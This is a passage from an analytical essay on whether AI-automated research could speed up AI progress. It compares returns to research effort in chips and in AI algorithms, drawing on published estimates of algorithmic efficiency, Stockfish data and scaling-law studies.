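The economist Robin Hanson objected to such equations before Yudkowsky wrote his. One can write down many growth equations, some with infinities and some without, Hanson (1999) argued in *Re: Hans Moravec*, so one should start with those that have best explained past economic growth. These usually have several inputs with diminishing returns to each:

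dY/dt = F₁^(a₁) × F₂^(a₂) × F₃^(a₃) × …

Y is output, each F is an input such as labour or equipment, and each exponent is below 1. Suppose there are three inputs, each with an exponent of 0.4. Doubling all three multiplies the right-hand side by 2.3 (increasing returns), while doubling only one multiplies it by 1.3 (decreasing returns). An explosion therefore depends on whether the input that AI changes is enough to move the total from decreasing to increasing returns.

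Hanson repeated the point in his 2008 online debate with Yudkowsky, later published as a book. He called Yudkowsky's model of the chip engineers "extremely stark" because it left out the inputs found in even the simplest growth models. He added that a loop in which each factor encourages the next need not accelerate.

For chips, the missing inputs are mostly physical. Suppose an 18-month generation consists of 12 months of thinking and 6 months of waiting for wafers and machines. Engineers who think 64 times as fast finish the thinking in six days, but they still wait 6 months, so the generation takes 6.2 months. Progress is 2.9 times as fast, and faster thinking alone can't make it more than 3 times as fast.

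Yudkowsky accepts that instruments could become the bottleneck, since sensors and mechanical tools have improved more slowly than computers. To test whether they already are, he suggests looking at whether laboratories close at night. If a laboratory closes so that its researchers can sleep, their thinking must limit it more than the equipment does. Most laboratories do close, though telescopes and particle accelerators run on full schedules. Chip plants run day and night, which suggests that equipment is at least part of the limit on process development, although owners also have financial reasons to keep the plants busy.

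If tools did become the bottleneck, firms would invest more in faster ones. But building a machine takes much longer than rewriting a program, so Yudkowsky concedes that the delay could still slow an intelligence explosion. Forethought notes that better algorithms avoid this delay because they run on existing hardware.

### Extrapolating the trend or modelling its causes

Yudkowsky once asked the futurist Ray Kurzweil why his chart showed Moore's law continuing at the same pace even after computers became a billion times as powerful as a human brain. Kurzweil replied that the trend would continue because of superintelligent machines. He seemed to suggest that the difficulty of improving chips might grow as fast as the machines' ability to improve them.

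In the law of motion, this is a return of exactly 1. Human engineers achieved a return of about 5, so it would have to drop just as AI took over the research. Yudkowsky saw no reason to expect such a coincidence. He asked readers to imagine minds that run a million times as fast as ours and do a year of thinking in 31 seconds. It would be odd to predict that these minds would also need 18 months to design the next chip.

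His general point comes from the economist Robert Lucas. In the 1970s the Federal Reserve tried to lower unemployment by accepting more inflation, relying on a trade-off between the two in past data. Employers and workers came to expect the inflation, and the trade-off shifted. Lucas concluded that forecasters should model the causes of a historical pattern, because the pattern may not hold when policy changes. By the same reasoning, a trend produced by human engineers may not continue once they are replaced.

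Hanson distrusted such models because the quantities in them, such as the difficulty of the next improvement, are hard to measure. He preferred the outside view, forecasting from similar past events and ignoring the details of the case. The events he used were the arrivals of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, each of which began a faster mode of growth. They led him to expect an economy that doubles every week to month, much faster than today's.

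The problem with the outside view is that people choose different comparisons. Kurzweil chose Moore's law, while a 2018 post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy compares machine design with computer chess. In chess, exponential growth in computing and algorithms produced only a steady, linear rise in skill ratings. If intelligence improved at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, it would grow barely faster than a straight line. However, chess ratings measure winning odds on a logarithmic scale, so the choice of unit explains some of the contrast with chips.

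The return to research is a compromise between the two methods. It uses measured quantities, as Hanson wanted, and links progress to effort instead of time. But economists measured it while human researchers, plants and tools all grew slowly together, so Lucas's warning applies to it too.

### Whether firms planned Moore's law

Fortune (2016) reported that Moore's law also gave the industry a road map every two years, which hundreds of manufacturers and suppliers used to coordinate their work. Yudkowsky suggests that Intel may have adjusted its research budget to meet the industry's expectations, spending more when improvements were hard and less when they were easy, though he had no internal data to check this.

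If firms set their research effort to meet a growth target, the target partly determined the effort. The ratio can still be correct. A firm that spends just enough to keep growth at 35% has to raise its effort by 35% × β/λ each year, so we can still infer the return from the growth in its effort.

But the steadiness of Moore's law would no longer be evidence that the return was steady. If effort had grown by 3.4% a year in the first half of the period and by 10.2% in the second, it would still have risen about 18-fold in total, and the average return would still be about 5. Shulman's two totals would be the same as if effort had grown steadily. The return, however, would have been 10 in the first half and only 3.4 in the second, and the later figure is the better guide to what comes next.

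The plan did not guarantee progress. Fortune (2024) noted that transistor counts were no longer doubling every two years, as transistors approached the size of atoms.

A target also makes it harder to predict what a firm would do with a surplus of researchers. If researchers cost 90% less, a firm that only wanted to stay on schedule could cut its research budget and keep the savings. A firm that wanted to go faster would need customers willing to pay for new plants more often and suppliers able to deliver machines ahead of the road map.

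## Measuring how fast AI algorithms improve

Algorithms can improve without new factories, but their improvement is harder to measure than that of chips. A chip performs a known number of operations per second at a known price, but algorithms have no such unit, so researchers measure how efficiently they reach a fixed level of performance.

Efficiency measured this way is a ratio, like price-performance, so one can count its doublings. Tripling every year is 1.6 doublings a year, compared with half a doubling under Moore's law. Better training data also reduces the compute needed, so figures for "algorithms" usually include the gains from data.

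### From two models to a yearly rate

Two models rarely perform equally well, so comparing them takes a scaling law, a rule that links training compute to performance. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, use a simple one:

C = k ln F + b

C is a model's score on a common scale of capability, and F is the number of operations used to train it. The slope k determines how much the score rises with compute, and b reflects the quality of the algorithms and data. The average estimate of k is 0.168, so doubling the compute adds about 0.12 to the score.

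On their scale, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 1.60 and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 1.97. Closing that gap of 0.37 through compute alone would take exp(0.37/0.168), or about 9, times GPT-4's training compute. AI companies mostly keep their training compute secret, so suppose for illustration that Anthropic used 1.5 times as much for Claude 3.5 Sonnet as OpenAI did for GPT-4. Better algorithms and data would then account for the remaining factor of 6, which is a 3.1-fold gain per year over the 19 months.

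The estimated rate of improvement is sensitive to k. Ho and colleagues get values of k from 0.12 to 0.20 depending on which models they use. For the same pair, the estimate is 5.4-fold a year at the low end of that range and 2.5-fold at the high end. A lower k means that models gain less from extra compute, so we have to attribute more of the improvement to algorithms.

Comparing a single pair of models can also mislead. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well on a fifth of the training compute, probably because OpenAI was already training more efficiently than Grok's developer, xAI. Treating the whole difference as one month's progress would imply that efficiency improves 5¹²-fold a year, or more than 200 million-fold, as Anson Ho points out in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026).

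### Estimates since 2020

The first estimates were for image recognition. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI found in 2020 that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, had fallen 44-fold by 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. In 2022 Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu found that image-recognition efficiency doubled about every nine months. In 2024 Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues used data from 2012 to 2023 to estimate that efficiency in language models rose about threefold a year for pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

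Models soon get nearly everything right on any one test, so Ho and colleagues (2025) combined 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks to get a longer record. They assumed that each result depends on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. To estimate k, they used three families of Meta's Llama models. Meta trained each family in several sizes with the same algorithms and data, so differences within a family should come from compute. With k fixed, they calculated b for other models. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, an efficiency gain of exp(0.297/0.168), or about sixfold a year. When they instead tracked the models with the best algorithms at each date, the gain was ninefold a year.

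Anson Ho's best guess in 2026 was higher still, at about tenfold a year. It also covers post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions, reason and carry out tasks. Ho describes the evidence as "pretty shoddy". One of the cases behind the guess compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a much later OpenAI model that took the same amount of compute to train but scores far higher on a general knowledge test. That comparison implies only a two- to fivefold gain per year. Ho also lists a threefold estimate by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025).

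Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the highest estimates, 16- to 60-fold a year. Scher fitted a line to the models that had reached each capability level with the least compute so far. Rohin Shah, a co-author of the *Rosetta Stone* paper, objected that the result depends heavily on a few models. Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3 used enormous amounts of compute to make up for weak algorithms, so almost any later model looks much more efficient. Catch-up progress also includes learning from rivals. Progress at the leading companies matters more for the question of self-improvement, because they have nobody to copy.

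| Estimate | Stage of training | Gain per year | Range | Doublings per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) | Pre-training | 3× | 1.5–64× | 1.6 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Mostly pre-training | 3× | 2–40× | 1.6 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Mostly pre-training | 6× | 1–50× | 2.6 |
| Epoch AI | All training | 10× | 2–50× | 3.3 |
| MIRI | Mostly pre-training, catch-up | 16–60× | | 4.0–5.9 |
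| Moore's law, for comparison | | 1.4× | | 0.5 |

Every central estimate has algorithms improving at least three times as fast as Moore's law, measured in doublings. But the ranges are so wide that the choice between a threefold and a tenfold improvement a year is partly subjective, and tenfold means about twice as many doublings as threefold.

### What AI companies have disclosed

Companies know their own training compute, so they could resolve much of the uncertainty about how fast algorithms improve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier.

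This roughly fits the outside estimates. In Ho and colleagues' data, the leading models' scores rose by 0.55 a year, of which algorithms and data contributed about 0.3, a little over half. *My picture of the present in AI* gives a guess of 60% to 80%. Kaplan's statement supports the upper part of that range for Anthropic, but it doesn't include a yearly rate to compare with the threefold or tenfold figures. Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers need it to find better algorithms.

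Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's record of pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that this loss has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than it did from 2022 until then. Converting this into a rate of algorithmic progress would require knowing how much more compute OpenAI used.

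Pre-training loss also does not reflect the effects of post-training. In *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reports Kaplan's comparison of GPT-4o with o1, one of the first models that OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering. Their losses are nearly identical, at about 0.904, but GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's version of a capability index and o1 scores 142.5. On the *Rosetta Stone* scale, they score 1.77 and 2.28. By the formula above, that difference is equivalent to about 21 times as much pre-training compute. Ho and Berg (2025) estimated a multiple of roughly ten for early reasoning models on science and mathematics tests.

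The threefold figure, which is the most cited, therefore leaves out a large recent source of progress. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best scores began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. A rate fitted to pre-training before 2024 may be out of date.

### Better algorithms or better data

If algorithmic efficiency improved tenfold a year, it would have risen about a million-fold in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Anson Ho finds that hard to reconcile with how similar the two models are. DeepSeek-V3 has a more efficient design, but most of its parts are recognisable from GPT-2.

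Better data may explain part of the improvement. Early models learned from raw web pages, whereas developers now filter and rewrite their training text and pay for specialised material. They can also use distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute, excluding the compute used to train the larger model. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce existing capabilities but doesn't show how to reach new ones, and it can inflate an estimate of progress that counts only the small model's training.

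Distillation cannot explain all of the gain, because Ho and colleagues still found a sixfold gain after dropping the models they knew to be distilled. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a contribution to the same debate, reports a gain of more than tenfold on a common-sense reasoning benchmark without distillation or synthetic data.

### Gains that grow with compute

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) offer another explanation that bears more directly on whether AI research could speed itself up. They tried to account for the historical gain by measuring how much individual components contributed. They took a small modern language model, swapped individual components for older versions, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss.

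Most of the components gave less than a twofold improvement. The measured improvement from all the changes together was 7.9-fold compared with a model from before 2017. Multiplying the separate gains would give 21.7-fold, but the improvements overlap. Generous allowances for data and other innovations raised the total to about 76-fold. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the improvement from 2012 to 2023 was 22,000-fold.

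Gundlach and colleagues then trained models of different sizes to see whether the gains depended on scale. They compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, which was standard before Google researchers introduced the Transformer in 2017. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The Transformer's advantage kept growing with the amount of training, but the gains from smaller improvements to the Transformer since 2017 did not.

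The reason is that the two designs have different scaling laws. For each, the part of the loss that training can remove falls as a power of compute, F^(−α), and α is larger for the Transformer. When two such curves have different exponents, the ratio between the compute they need is itself a power of compute:

Transformer's advantage = constant × F^p

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the Transformer's advantage grows by 63% a year when training compute follows its historical trend, which they put at 4.1-fold growth a year. That makes p equal to ln(1.63)/ln(4.1), or about 0.35. Ten times the compute therefore makes the advantage about 2.2 times as large, even if nobody has had a new idea.

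They found a second gain of this kind in how developers divide compute between model size and the amount of data. An earlier rule favoured models that were too large for their data. In 2022 DeepMind researchers published a better rule, known as Chinchilla scaling. Following the old rule wastes more compute as the compute budget grows.

Extrapolated to the compute of 2023, the gains are 352-fold from the switch to Transformers, 3.7-fold from Chinchilla scaling and 2.6-fold from everything else. Together they come to about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year from 2012 to 2023. The first two gains, which depend on scale, make up 88% of the total in logarithmic terms. The total is still below 22,000-fold, or 2.5-fold a year over the same period, but the gap is small enough that data and omitted innovations could account for it.

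At 10¹⁶ operations, a tiny amount by current standards, the same innovations might have given only a 20-fold gain. A developer who stayed at that scale would have seen gains of about 1.3-fold a year, slightly slower than Moore's law.

In a software-only acceleration, with no new chips, developers would still benefit from the Transformer, but its advantage would stop growing. If much of the measured progress came from the growth of that advantage, we cannot credit that progress to researchers, and adding AI researchers would not reproduce it.

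The evidence for such a large effect is limited. The LSTM experiments used fewer than 10¹⁷ operations, so the 2023 figure extrapolates by a factor of more than 100,000. Gundlach and colleagues also ran no experiments on data and left out reasoning models. Anson Ho notes that capabilities improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain if progress depends on compute growth.

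Another comparison avoids the problem by holding performance at a modest level. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's pre-training loss 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Researchers can therefore make rapid progress without scaling up, at least on a target that is well known and takes little compute to test.

### Choosing what to compare with

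Because of scale-dependence, the rate of progress also depends on which old algorithm is used as the baseline. Suppose a company trains ever larger Transformers and uses a "mixture of experts" design, which activates only part of the network for each word. Gundlach and colleagues assume that this design halves the compute needed at every scale. The company's algorithms then appear to improve by 63% a year compared with an LSTM, but not at all compared with an ordinary Transformer, because they always need exactly half as much compute as the ordinary Transformer does.

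Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that such algorithms weaken the case for an explosion but thinks the effect is probably small. Davidson guesses that AI companies measure their progress every few months. If a company compares its latest algorithm with the previous quarter's at the scale it now uses, both are Transformers, so the comparison excludes the Transformer's advantage over LSTMs and mostly measures the contribution of new ideas.

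This is the right way to measure progress for this purpose, but it justifies using only the figures that companies have produced with this method. The public estimates of threefold and sixfold come from comparing models released years apart, and they depend on the assumption that an algorithm's gain is the same at every scale. Ho and colleagues say they lacked the data to test this assumption.

Chips raise fewer of these difficulties. If a new chip performs twice as many operations per dollar, a small experiment, a huge training run and a weather forecast can all get about twice the computing for the money. The gain doesn't depend on how the new chip compares with one from ten years ago.

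Chips are not perfectly general either, since graphics processors suit some calculations much better than others. Software engineers also have to keep rewriting training programs so that faster chips do not sit idle. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that the usual measures of algorithmic efficiency leave out this work, because they are based on the number of operations and not on how long the operations take. Its benefits are counted as growth in compute instead. Some of the contrast between chips and algorithms therefore comes from how the gains are counted, but algorithmic gains do depend on scale and on the task.

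### Which kind of progress adds researchers

All the yearly rates above are for training, but the number of AI workers a company can run depends on inference efficiency, the work a trained model does per unit of compute.

A gain in training efficiency translates roughly into a smaller gain in the efficiency of running a model. The compute needed to train a model is proportional to its size multiplied by the amount of data, while the compute needed to run it is proportional to its size alone. Under Chinchilla scaling, size and data grow in equal proportion. If a sixfold gain in training efficiency lets a developer shrink both equally, each falls by a factor of √6, or about 2.4. The same chips can then run about 2.4 times as many copies of an equally capable AI.

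If better algorithms only reduced the amount of data needed, the model would stay the same size and no extra copies could be run. If they only shrank the model, six times as many copies could be run. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues found that most of the gain in language models came from using data more efficiently, which would put the increase in copies towards the low end of this range. But small changes to their statistical method could reverse that finding.

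The conversion greatly affects how fast an AI workforce would grow. Chan and colleagues write that after full automation, the current pace of efficiency improvements would expand the workforce 100-fold over months or years. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, this expansion would take 2.6 years. If it improves 2.4-fold a year, the expansion would take a little over five years.

It also changes the threshold for acceleration. The earlier condition required r × s to exceed 1, where s is the percentage rise in research effort from a 1% rise in efficiency. When model size and training data shrink equally, a 1% gain in training efficiency adds about 0.5% to the number of copies, so a return measured in training efficiency would have to exceed about 2.

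Reasoning models also make algorithmic progress harder to measure, because they reach higher capability partly by using more compute on each answer. Training efficiency goes up, but the same chips may run fewer of these models at once. Whether the gain outweighs the loss depends on how much better the models are at research.

A developer can also use the savings to train a more capable model instead of running more copies of the old one. We cannot work out from capability scores how many researchers the added capability is worth. Ho and colleagues set the zero of their scale at the difficulty of one benchmark, and any other zero would have fitted the data equally well. GPT-5's score of 2.65 is 66% higher than GPT-4's, but with a different zero it could be 20% higher or three times as high, so it makes no sense to count doublings on such a scale.

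Ho and colleagues also convert the scores into the length of task a model can complete, measured in human working time. This length grows about 7.6-fold a year. Task length has a true zero, unlike the scores, but by Tadepalli's argument about capability, a model that can finish tasks eight times as long is not necessarily worth eight copies of its predecessor.

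## Estimating the return to research in AI

Research effort is also hard to measure in AI, because universities published much of the early work, AI companies disclose little about their research staff, and ideas move freely between fields. Tamay Besiroglu's *Are Models Getting Harder to Find?* was an early attempt to apply the chip method to machine learning. He later worked with Ege Erdil and Anson Ho on *Estimating Idea Production*, a 2024 survey. Most later estimates for AI use its methods or results.

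These estimates use the number of researchers, or a proxy for it, as the only input. They therefore attribute to researchers any progress that came from more compute for experiments, which makes the estimated returns too high.

### A chess program with good records

The best data come from Stockfish, a free chess program whose developers record how much playing strength each version gains. Erdil and colleagues converted these gains into efficiency using the project's measurements of how much stronger the program gets when it runs faster. Doubling its computing power adds about 99 points on the Elo scale, the standard chess rating.

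They measured effort by the number of tests completed per day on Fishtest, the platform where developers try out proposed changes. Because this measure counts experiments, it reflects the computing power available for testing as well as the developers' work.

Between 2013 and 2024, efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23%, so the simple ratio is 2.4. But Erdil and colleagues had 255 measurements of efficiency, enough to estimate λ and β separately. They found a λ of 0.39 and a β of 0.48, which give a return of 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15. The threshold of 1 is little more than one standard error away, so the data do not rule out a return above it.

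The simple ratio is almost three times too high because progress was not steady. At a return of 0.83, 23% annual growth in tests can sustain only 19% annual growth in efficiency. On this estimate, much of the 55% efficiency growth came from a period when improvements were easier to find. If Stockfish's efficiency gains fed back fully into its own development, each doubling would take about 6% longer than the one before.

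Erdil and colleagues also checked whether the number of tests affected progress. If it had no effect, evidence this strong for an effect would turn up only about four times in 1,000. They could not rule out that part of the link arose because people ran more tests when the program looked ready to improve.

The same check gave a much weaker result for the US economy. Productivity and the number of researchers had risen so closely together that 66 years of data were only about as useful for separating λ from β as three independent observations. Erdil and colleagues could not reject the possibility that research effort had no effect on productivity, and they consider Bloom and colleagues' other cases open to similar criticism. The check cannot be run on the chip data behind the 18-fold figure, because Bloom and colleagues assumed a constant rate of progress. The return for chips is much higher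 than the return for Stockfish, but the evidence that research effort caused the progress is weaker for chips.

Epoch AI gives Stockfish more weight than any other software field because its data are the best, and treats the result as weak evidence against self-sustaining acceleration. Forethought considers image recognition more relevant because it is closer to modern AI. Stockfish is probably more useful as a warning about the simple ratio than as an estimate of the return to AI research, because a chess program has one narrow goal and its developers can test a small change with few resources.

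### Four fields with one growth rate each

For most software, the only record of progress is an average rate over several years, which is not enough to determine the three unknowns in the law of motion, λ, β and θ. Erdil and colleagues therefore used Bayesian inference, starting with a wide range of possible values and giving more weight to those that made the observed progress likely. Before this weighting, the return had a median of 1 and a 90% chance of lying between 0.03 and 37.

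Computer vision, the analysis of images, shows how the calculation works. The compute needed to train a system to a given level of performance halved every nine months from 2012 to 2022, so efficiency grew at a continuously compounded rate of

g_A = ln(2)/0.75 = 92% a year

For effort, Erdil and colleagues searched OpenAlex, a database of academic papers, for work on both computer vision and deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers. They counted the unique authors. The ratio they report implies that the number of authors grew by about 64% a year, which gives

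r = 92% / 64% ≈ 1.45

The Bayesian calculation allows for random variation in progress and for different values of λ and β. It gives a median of 1.44 and a 90% interval of 0.82 to 2.42, with more than three-quarters of the probability above 1.

Erdil and colleagues did the same for three other fields. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error, in this case on Atari video games. SAT solvers are programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. Linear programming finds the best plan under fixed constraints, such as the cheapest way to supply a chain of shops.

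| Field | Period | Time for efficiency to double | Simple ratio | Median return | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

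All four medians exceed 1, but only the interval for SAT solvers lies entirely above 1. That estimate also has the roughest data. Erdil and colleagues took the two-year doubling time from a study that found algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware, and assumed that hardware had followed Moore's law.

The figures also measure different kinds of efficiency. The computer vision figure measures efficiency in training compute, while the reinforcement learning figure measures how much practice a system needs. Neither directly measures how many AI workers a fixed stock of chips can run.

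Each field has only one growth rate, so nobody can check whether the law of motion fits the data. The medians for computer vision and reinforcement learning are close to the simple ratios, but the simple ratio was far too high for Stockfish. If the simple ratio for computer vision were too high by the same factor, the return there would be 0.5.

The separate values of λ and β are even less reliable. The median λ for computer vision is 1.41, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.7 times as fast. Since researchers duplicate some of each other's work, the speed of progress would probably less than double. The 90% interval for λ runs from 0.29 to 6.0, so even if the estimated return is about right, the data barely constrain how quickly an automated field would accelerate.

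### Extending the estimates to language models

Forethought's Eth and Davidson started from these results and added an estimate for algorithms in general. In a study of many classes of algorithm, the median improvement on problems with large datasets was 28% a year. They compared this with American figures from 1970 to 2014, when the number of programming jobs rose about 12-fold and the number of computer-science degrees 20- to 25-fold. Both increases amount to roughly 7% a year, and dividing 28% by 7% gives a return of about 4. They advise treating this figure with great caution, since most programmers do not invent algorithms.

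Eth and Davidson argued that the true return for AI is higher than the estimates from training efficiency, because those estimates leave out post-training and techniques that make a finished model run faster. Including these might double the estimate, and counting new capabilities might double it again. Their best guess was between 1 and 4, which they lowered to between 0.5 and 2 for a scenario with constant hardware.

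The upward adjustments are reasonable only if the count of researchers already includes the people who produced the extra progress. Suppose that pre-training efficiency grows by 110% a year and post-training adds another 110%. If total effort grows by 85% a year, counting both gains raises the return from 1.3 to 2.6. But if the original count covered only pre-training researchers, and adding the post-training teams raises the growth in effort to 120%, the return is only 1.8.

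In 2025, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill updated the estimates for computer vision and reinforcement learning and added language models. Chan and colleagues report Ho and Whitfill's central estimates as 1.2 to 1.9, with 90% intervals of 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. The highest of these is for language models. The estimate for language models has the same weaknesses as the earlier ones, because the method still relies on published papers to measure effort and on an average rate of progress.

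Tadepalli used the number of staff at AI companies instead. In his data, efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year (a continuously compounded rate of about 92%), while staff numbers grew 2.3- to 2.4-fold. He estimated a return of 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52, so his central estimate is barely above the threshold.

Tadepalli also estimated a return for capability of 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22), based on how quickly the length of tasks that AI can complete has grown. In his model, both returns must exceed 1, and the efficiency return is the lower of the two in 80% of his simulations.

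### Choosing whom to count

The estimates for language models depend heavily on the assumed rates of algorithmic progress and staff growth. The table below gives the simple ratio for rates of progress from Tadepalli's figure up to Epoch AI's tenfold estimate, with staff growing two- to threefold a year.

| Efficiency gain per year | Staff grow 2× a year | Staff grow 2.35× a year | Staff grow 3× a year |
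|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| 3× | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 6× | 2.6 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| 10× | 3.3 | 2.7 | 2.1 |

Uncertainty about efficiency matters more than uncertainty about staff. Tadepalli calculates that knowing the rate of efficiency progress would resolve 45% of the uncertainty about whether an intelligence explosion occurs, while knowing all the other inputs would resolve 24%.

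Staff numbers also leave out much of the research behind language models. AI companies use ideas from universities and from each other, just as Intel drew on research elsewhere in the chip industry. Counting only Intel's research halved the estimated return for chips, and counting only the staff of fast-growing AI companies probably also makes the estimate for AI too low.

A count of published authors includes more of the research community, but it leaves out people who build models without writing papers. This omission has come to matter more as companies have taken over more of the research. If the number of uncounted company researchers grew faster than the number of authors, total effort grew faster than the count, and the true return is lower than the estimate.

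Someone who counts authors also has to decide where a field ends. Erdil and colleagues note that, for a chess program, one could count only the people working on the leading engines or everyone who works on game-playing programs. A narrow count often grows much faster because it starts from a small base.

The effect can be large. In computer vision, growth of 64% a year for ten years multiplies the number of authors nearly 600-fold. This is possible because few people in the field used deep learning in 2012. Many who adopted it later already worked on images, so they appear as new researchers in the narrow count even though they only changed methods.

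If the number of all computer-vision researchers grew by 20% a year, for example, the return would be 4.6, close to the chip figure. But this count would include people whose work had nothing to do with making neural networks more efficient. An ideal count would weight each group by how much it contributed, but nobody has the data to do that.

Erdil and colleagues suggest choosing the measure of effort that best explains the variation in progress. In practice this often fails, because no available measure explains progress much better than assuming that effort has no influence. The approach is impossible with only one growth rate.

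Measuring research effort by headcount also weights all researchers equally. A company that expands quickly may have to hire less experienced people, so its effective research effort grows more slowly than its staff. If the average quality of staff fell by 10% a year, Tadepalli's estimate of the return would rise from 1.07 to about 1.2. The estimate would fall if companies instead attracted better researchers as they grew.

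AI tools create the opposite problem in recent data. If the tools let each employee do 20% more research every year, effective labour grows about 2.8-fold a year instead of 2.35-fold. The return then drops to 0.9, because the same progress took a larger increase in effort. Cunningham and colleagues include the compute that runs AI assistants as a separate input and weight the growth of each input by its share of spending.

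### Why the return is lower than for chips

The estimated return to research is about 5 for chips, while the central estimates for AI are mostly between 1 and 2. For the true return to be below 1, the chip estimate would have to be more than about five times the true value, but an AI estimate of 1.44 would only have to be more than 44% too high. The margin for AI may be even smaller, because the threshold for a return measured in training efficiency may be closer to 2.

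Algorithmic efficiency in computer vision grew by 92% a year, 2.6 times as fast as transistor counts, which grew by 35%. But research effort in computer vision grew by 64% a year, more than nine times as fast as research effort in chips, which grew by 6.8%.

The simplest explanation is that the difficulty of finding improvements rises faster in AI than in chips. With λ at 1, a return of 1.45 implies a β of 0.69, compared with 0.2 for chips. If effort stayed constant, each doubling of efficiency would then cut the growth rate by 38%, compared with 13% for a doubling in chips.

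A sudden surge in effort could also make the return look too low, because progress takes time to catch up. Suppose a field has the same return as chips, 5, with λ at 0.4, close to the Stockfish value, and β at 0.08. It has been improving by 35% a year when research effort starts to grow by 64% a year. After ten years, the law of motion gives

A^0.08 = 1 + 0.08 × 0.35 × (e^2.56 − 1)/0.256 ≈ 2.3, and therefore ln A ≈ 10.4

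This is average growth of 104% a year, so the simple ratio is only 1.6, even though the true return is 5. The Bayesian estimates rule this out less firmly than their intervals suggest, because Erdil and colleagues chose starting assumptions that make steady growth the typical case. But the explanation works only if λ is small. If λ were 1 and β were 0.2, the ratio after ten years would already be 3.3, well above the estimates for computer vision.

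The older software fields had no such surge. Their ratios imply that the number of authors grew by about 8% a year for SAT solvers and 7% for linear programming, close to the growth in chip research. The median return was 3.5 for SAT solvers but only 1.08 for linear programming. Software returns therefore vary widely even when effort grows slowly, and both medians are below the chip figure.

Chips also benefited from worldwide investment, including research outside the chip industry that is not included in the industry's budgets. This may have made the return for chips look higher than it was. AI research similarly benefited from better chips that its own researchers did not develop. Correcting for outside help would lower both estimated returns, so such help does not clearly explain the gap between them.

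Another hypothesis is that gains in efficiency are tied to growth in resources. In several fields, about half of the improvement in performance has come from using more resources and half from using them more efficiently. In computer vision, better algorithms account for about 40% of the improvement from 2012 to 2022, and more compute and data account for the rest. In language models, algorithms improve threefold a year while training compute grows 4.1-fold, so algorithms account for 44% of the growth in effective compute.

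This pattern would imply a return to research, r, near 1 if the same budget paid for both research and resources. Suppose a developer always spends the next dollar where it improves performance most, and everything grows at a steady rate. Spending on research and on resources then grows at the same rate, g. Efficiency grows at r × g, while a resource that the developer buys and accumulates grows at g. If efficiency and the resource grow equally fast, r must be 1.

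The American economy fits the hypothesis fairly well. Output rises by about 0.3% when the stock of buildings and machines rises by 1%, so an even split predicts a return of 0.3 for productivity research, which is close to Bloom and colleagues' estimate. SAT solvers do not fit, since algorithms and hardware contributed about equally but the estimated return is 3.5, possibly because researchers in that field got faster computers without having to pay for their development.

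AI companies buy much of their additional compute from their own budgets, so the argument should apply better to them. If we use training compute as the measure of the resource, the return for language models is ln(3)/ln(4.1), or 0.78. But this is a return to spending, so it isn't directly comparable with the estimates based on researchers. The argument also assumes that efficiency and resources grow equally fast, without explaining why they should.

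## Accounting for the compute that AI experiments use

The estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for AI attribute progress to researchers, but that progress also required more chips. If AI systems took over the research while the stock of chips stayed the same, there would be more researchers but no more compute for their experiments. The more the added compute contributed to past progress, the more this would lower the return.

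### How researchers test an idea

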